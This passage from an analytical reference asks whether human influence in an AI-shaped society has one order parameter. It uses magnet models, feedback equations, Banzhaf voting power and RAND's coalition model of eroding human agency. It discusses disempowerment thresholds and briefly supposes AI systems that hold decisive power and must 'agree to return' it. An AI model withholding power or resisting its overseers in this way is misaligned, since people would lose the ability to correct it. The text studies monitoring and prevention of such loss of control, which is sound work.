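| Largest covariance eigenvalue | 400 cells, 1,000 readings per window | shocks spread over the system | 19 years |
| Sentinel nodes | about 100 nodes, 250 readings at each step | map of the network | 5 years |
| Diffusion map | 83 variables, 6,600 readings per simulation | closeness to the tipping point | 127 years |
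| Edge state | none, if the model is right | a trustworthy model | – |

The sentinel test needed five years' worth of readings at each step, with the driving condition held constant. Labour share and Anthropic's Economic Index don't come close to meeting that requirement, so applying a diffusion map or a causal marker to them would mostly find patterns in noise.

A simple version of the edge state idea could be tested now. Some employers cut positions after adopting AI and later restored them. Those who barely managed to restore them were probably closer to the boundary than those who did so easily. Researchers could ask what the employers who struggled lacked, such as people able to train newcomers, written procedures or access to old cases, and consider monitoring those things. They would also need to include employers who tried to restore positions and failed, because comparing only the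 successes could miss what determined whether an employer succeeded.

Deliberate shocks are the other realistic option. Suppose ten offices in each of two sectors work without AI for a few days. The human share of decisions rises by 10 percentage points and then drifts back, at a rate of 0.1 per week in the first sector and 0.2 in the second. Five weeks later, 6.1 points of the rise remain in the first sector and 3.7 in the second. If each office's audit is off by 2 points, comparing one office from each sector can't reliably show the difference. Averaging the ten offices in each sector gives a difference of 2.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, which is enough to detect it.

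This would identify the slower sector, but not necessarily the one closer to tipping, because some kinds of work may always recover slowly. The offices would have to repeat the exercise, perhaps a year later. A sector whose recovery had slowed markedly by then would be a stronger candidate than one that had always been slow.

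## Does human influence have a single order parameter?

Human influence probably has no single order parameter for a whole society, though one variable could dominate for a while near a particular tipping point. An order parameter is a single quantity that distinguishes two states of a whole system and that the other variables follow near the transition. The order parameter differs among the delegation models described earlier, and power divided between people and AI systems doesn't behave like an amount that drains away. Figures without a named source were calculated for this reference.

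### Magnets and Haken's principle

The standard example is a magnet. In the simplest model, each atom points up (+1) or down (−1), and the magnetisation m is the average over all atoms. In a hot magnet the directions are random and m is zero. Below a critical temperature the atoms align one another, and m settles at a positive or negative value. Suppose each atom responds to the average of all the others. With the temperature T in units of the critical temperature,

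dm/dt = −m + tanh(m/T).

For small values, tanh(m/T) is nearly m/T, so above the critical temperature a small magnetisation dies away at the rate 1 − 1/T. This rate is 0.5 at T = 2, 0.09 at T = 1.1 and zero at T = 1. A disturbance that turns some atoms up and equally many down leaves m unchanged and dies away at rate 1 at any temperature, so only disturbances to the average slow down near T = 1.

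The physicist Hermann Haken, who started from the theory of lasers, generalised this into what he called the slaving principle: near such a transition, fast variables follow slow ones. In the benefits office this reference used to introduce the slow direction, the backlog adjusts within days and skill takes weeks, so the backlog should settle at about 0.5 units for each unit of missing skill. The exact figure is 0.56 when skill recovers at 0.1 per week and 0.505 when it recovers at 0.01, so the approximation improves as skill recovers more slowly. *On the Concept of Dynamical Reduction* (2019) makes the general point that eliminating fast variables works best when the remaining ones neither grow nor decay, as at a tipping point.

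### Three meanings that coincide in a magnet

The "order parameter" of human influence could mean the quantity people value, the quantity that distinguishes the two outcomes, or the quantity that slows down before a tipping point. For someone who wants a magnet, magnetisation is all three, but in other systems these are different quantities.

| System | What people value | What tells the outcomes apart | What slows |
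|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | magnetisation | magnetisation | magnetisation |
| Atlantic circulation | heat carried north | strength of the circulation | mainly temperature and salinity of the deep Atlantic |
| Office where somebody always tries the AI | fair decisions that people can still change | delegation or skill | delegation, mixed with skill if skill is slow to rebuild |
| Society | several kinds of influence | unknown | unknown |

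The first column has no single entry for society. *Human empowerment in an AI society* counts individual loss of agency, people imposing their will on others, humanity's loss of steering ability and cultural drift away from human origins as separate forms of disempowerment. They needn't occur together. For example, if a government used AI to enforce its rulers' wishes, the rulers would stay firmly in charge while most people lost their say. But people can value many things in a system that has only one slow variable, so these distinctions alone don't show whether human influence has a single order parameter.

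### The case for one variable

AI capability puts pressure on every sector at once. It corresponds to the temperature of the magnet, not to its magnetisation. *The Role of Synergetics in Science* calls such a quantity a control parameter, one that is mostly fixed from outside. A shared control parameter can move a hundred sectors in the same direction even if none of them affects another, so a common trend doesn't show that society is a single system.

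Feedback between systems is a better argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a loss of human influence in the economy, culture or the state weakens it in the other two. Let e, c and s be the losses in each, with time in years. Suppose each system would recover at rate 1 by itself, and each adds to the others' losses with strength g:

de/dt = −e + g(c + s),

and likewise for c and s. If all three have lost the same amount, the loss dies away at the rate 1 − 2g. Differences between them die away at 1 + g. With g = 0.4 these rates are 0.2 and 1.4, and as g approaches 0.5 the first goes to zero. The three systems then behave like one, and their average is the order parameter.

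Even when links are unequal, any system near a simple tipping point, such as a fold, has exactly one slow direction. This is a theorem, and it applies to societies as well as lakes, provided they have such a tipping point.

### A slow direction without a name

The theorem doesn't identify the variable. Suppose the economy recovers at 1 per year, the state at 0.5 and culture at 0.1, because each generation passes habits to the next. With links of equal strength g between them, the tipping point is now at g = 0.16. Along the slow direction, each unit of loss in culture comes with 0.40 units in the state and 0.22 in the economy, so the slow fluctuations in the economy would have 5% of the variance of those in culture. An analyst who knew only that a slow direction existed might spend years studying labour share, where the slowdown would barely show.

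The same problem arises in much simpler physical systems. *Nonlocal Quantum Phase Transitions* (2026) describes a system with two recovery rates, only one of which falls to zero at the critical point. The variable that slows down is a mixture of the two original variables, in proportions that depend on the system's settings.

The theorem also describes only small disturbances close to one tipping point, and *Discrete Dynamics of Complex Systems* likewise limits Haken's principle to situations where large-scale behaviour changes qualitatively. Farther from the tipping point, several variables may recover at similar speeds, and then none of them can represent the others. In the office where somebody always tries the AI, the slow direction starts as almost pure skill and ends as equal parts skill and delegation, so an order parameter found today could be the wrong one in five years.

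With several thresholds, there may be several slow directions. Delegation slows in two of the models covered so far, human capacity in another, and the belief that an AI shares with its users in a fourth. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) adds a community's stock of general knowledge. People must keep learning to sustain it, and very accurate AI agents remove much of the incentive to learn, which can create a tipping point. Modestly accurate AI can leave people better off overall, so this threshold might lie at a different level of AI capability from the one for delegation. If each model is right about its own part of society, people could lose general knowledge while their control over benefit claims remained stable, or the reverse.

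### Fifty votes, forty-nine votes and one

A deeper objection is that influence is a relation among actors. For example, an AI system might hold 50 votes on a board, a ministry 49 and a citizens' panel 1, with 51 needed to pass a proposal. The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose invented in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965, measures a member's power by counting the winning combinations in which that member is critical, meaning that the combination would lose if the member withdrew.

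- AI and ministry have 99 votes, and both are critical.
- AI and panel have 51 votes, and both are critical.
- All three have 100 votes, and only the AI is critical.

That makes five critical positions. The AI holds three, the ministry one and the panel one, so their shares of power are 60%, 20% and 20%. The ministry's 49 votes give it no more power than the panel's single vote. Moving votes between the three can change their power a lot or not at all.

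| Votes (AI, ministry, panel) | Power of the AI | Power of the ministry | Power of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 50, 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 50, 49, 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 50, 25, 25 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 51, 48, 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The number of votes or decisions a party holds is thus a poor guide to its power. When the AI's votes rise from 49 to 51, its power jumps from 20% to 100%. Human influence falls abruptly, but there is no feedback loop and no recovery that could slow down beforehand, so even perfect monitoring of fluctuations would give no warning.

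The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but real members have habits that make some combinations more likely than others. If the ministry and the panel in the second row always voted together, they would have 50 votes against the AI's 50, and each side could block the other. If the panel instead always followed the AI's advice, the AI would in effect have 51 votes and all the power, though nobody had transferred a vote.

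Deference to AI can be strong even among experts. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced data analysts work with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of four analytical choices. The analysts made every decision themselves, yet chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when justifying their choices. The study covers only choices where the evidence supported either option, so experts may resist more when the AI is plainly wrong.

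The experiment also weakens the objection, because it measures a relation. Randomising the advice shows how much an outcome depends on it, and researchers could randomise people's stated wishes to measure how much outcomes depend on those. But each measurement applies only to one decision and one set of actors. Adding the measurements up requires choosing weights, and the total may not have dynamics of its own.

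### Coalitions on a board of nine

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, is the most developed attempt to measure this relation. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome together, and a decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member to do so. The model's three measures are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition. AI can reduce human agency by removing people from decisions, by joining the groups that decide, or by controlling the agenda (the options people see).

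A board of nine members with one vote each shows what these measures add. Any five members form a minimal coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. In this example, AI systems replace the people one at a time.

| People on the board | Human share of seats | Minimal coalitions made up only of people |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 126 |
| 8 | 89% | 56 |
| 7 | 78% | 21 |
| 6 | 67% | 6 |
| 5 | 56% | 1 |
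| 4 | 44% | 0 |

The first AI member takes a ninth of the seats but removes more than half of the coalitions in which people can decide by themselves. The size of a minimal coalition stays at five, and people's share of the Banzhaf index exactly equals their share of seats. So human influence on the same board falls steeply, stays constant or declines steadily, depending on the measure. The steep fall isn't a tipping point, because reappointing one person reverses the last step.

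Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition, such as the AI with 51 votes, is decisive for all choices. They use this state as a reference point for monitoring how far a society is from irreversibility. But a human dictator would also meet the definition, and an outside authority that could still change the voting rules could undo the state. Additional assumptions are needed to explain why the loss of human influence would last. Boudreaux gives three in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026): the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the expertise, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly.

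The distance to the end state is therefore not a recovery rate, and the number of coalitions can stay constant for years while people lose the ability to use them. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing separately whether organisations could restore human decision-making. They also propose minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas, set according to each area's needs. Such a minimum would be a policy choice, not an estimate of where society tips.

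### Control without a controller

If nobody holds control on behalf of humanity, it may seem meaningless to ask how much control humanity has left. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that humanity differs in kind from a company or a state because nobody is in charge of it, it has never stated its goals, and nobody designed a mechanism for steering it. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating each other. Control is also relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can gain control while another loses it in the same event.

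The best reply to the first part is that a magnet's magnetisation is an order parameter even though no atom decides it. A collective can also act without a central authority. Chin and colleagues mention the ozone layer, which gradually began to recover after people noticed it was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) offers a formal version of this reply. It treats a deployed AI system as a rule that turns many people's preferences into an outcome, and judges the rule by formal criteria. This gives collective control a meaning but doesn't reduce it to one number, because a system could meet some criteria and fail others.

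The second part of the argument is harder to answer. If a ministry uses AI to overrule its local offices, the ministry's influence grows and the offices' influence shrinks. To add these into a single total, we have to decide how much each counts. This problem doesn't arise for magnets because their atoms are interchangeable.

Society may be becoming more like a magnet, though. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the business market for access to language models by late 2025. They warn that a few systems that make the same mistakes could replace many human decision-makers whose mistakes are scattered. Shared mistakes are common shocks, which don't by themselves strengthen the links between institutions. But those links would strengthen if institutions also came to depend on each other through the same suppliers, and a single slow variable would then be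 more plausible than it is now.

### Resistance, delay and two slow variables

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual loss of influence include feedback that worsens the loss but none that opposes it. Workers have resisted before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters bargained for limits on AI in 2023. He expects resistance to grow, partly because many of the workers now threatened are skilled professionals who can organise. Fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

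Opposing feedback doesn't rule out a slow variable. It is the term −e in the equations for the economy, culture and state, and without it the system would have no stable equilibrium to lose. Resistance would make that term larger and move the tipping point farther away. So the dispute is about whether resistance can keep pace with AI, and Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

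His objection has more force if resistance comes late. Suppose people correct a loss x at rate b, but respond to its size τ years ago:

dx/dt = −b · x(t − τ).

The loss dies away only if b·τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. If elections delay the response by four years, a correction rate above 0.39 per year makes society overshoot and swing between too much delegation and too little. *Synergetic System Analysis for the Delay-Induced Hopf Bifurcation in the Wright Equation* studies a nonlinear equation with this kind of delay and describes the start of the oscillation with two order parameters. One isn't enough because the present loss doesn't show whether the loss is rising or falling. If three blocs of countries developed independently, each could have one or two slow variables of its own.

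### Do societies vary along one dimension?

Historical data seem to favour a single variable. A 2018 analysis by Peter Turchin and colleagues covered 414 past societies from 30 regions, spanning 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. One principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation, accounted for about three quarters of it. If every pair of characteristics were equally correlated, that share would imply a correlation of about 0.72.

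Jaeweon Shin and colleagues reanalysed the same databank in 2020 and found a less uniform path. Societies first grew mainly in scale, then improved their information processing and economic systems, and then grew in scale again. They diverged before the second of these shifts and became more alike after it. A single score hides these changes. Three of Turchin's nine characteristics also measure size directly, which makes the dominant component more likely to resemble size. None of the nine measures how much say ordinary people had, so an empire and a democracy with the same population and bureaucracy could score alike.

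Turchin's component describes how societies differ from one another. Even if it captured all of those differences, it wouldn't identify a slow direction, along which a single society takes longest to recover from a disturbance. Similarly, height, arm length and shoe size vary together across adults, but that doesn't show how fast someone regains weight after an illness.

Data from a single society can mislead as well. Suppose ten measures of delegation each rise by 20 points over a decade because AI improves, and each also fluctuates independently by about 2 points. The first principal component accounts for 90% of the variation, even though no measure affects any other and each may recover from disturbances at its own speed. After the trend is removed, no component dominates, and each measure accounts for a tenth of the remaining variation. A dominant component can reflect a common driver,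 large shocks or slow recovery, and researchers can only distinguish these with data on how disturbances fade.

### Evidence for one, several or none

To find out, researchers would have to start the same kind of disturbance in different systems and compare the results. If human influence in the economy suddenly falls by 9 points in the three linked systems with g = 0.4, the economy is still 1.7 points below normal three years later, and culture and the state are each 1.6 points below. If the loss begins in culture, the result is almost the same, with culture 1.7 points below normal and the other two 1.6. Without links, the system that took the shock would be 0.4 points below normal after three years, and the other two would not have changed.

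| Slow variables | Recovery from shocks in different places | Change as AI takes over more work |
|---|---|---|
| One | losses soon reach the same proportions, wherever they began | one common recovery rate falls |
| Several | proportions depend on where the loss began, or recovery swings back and forth | two or more rates fall, perhaps at different times |
| None | each loss fades at its usual speed | influence declines but no recovery slows |

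The proportions needn't be equal, as the example with slow-changing culture showed, but they do have to be the same after every kind of shock. A common recovery rate that never fell would show that the systems are linked, but not that they are approaching a tipping point.

The measurements would have to be better than any available now. If each reading were off by 2 points, the error would hide a single country's loss of 1.6 points, so researchers would have to average about ten regions that suffered the same shock, as with the offices that worked without AI for a few days. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making. Such audits could begin to supply the data if researchers repeated them several times at the same institutions after an outage, or after a law gave decisions back to people.
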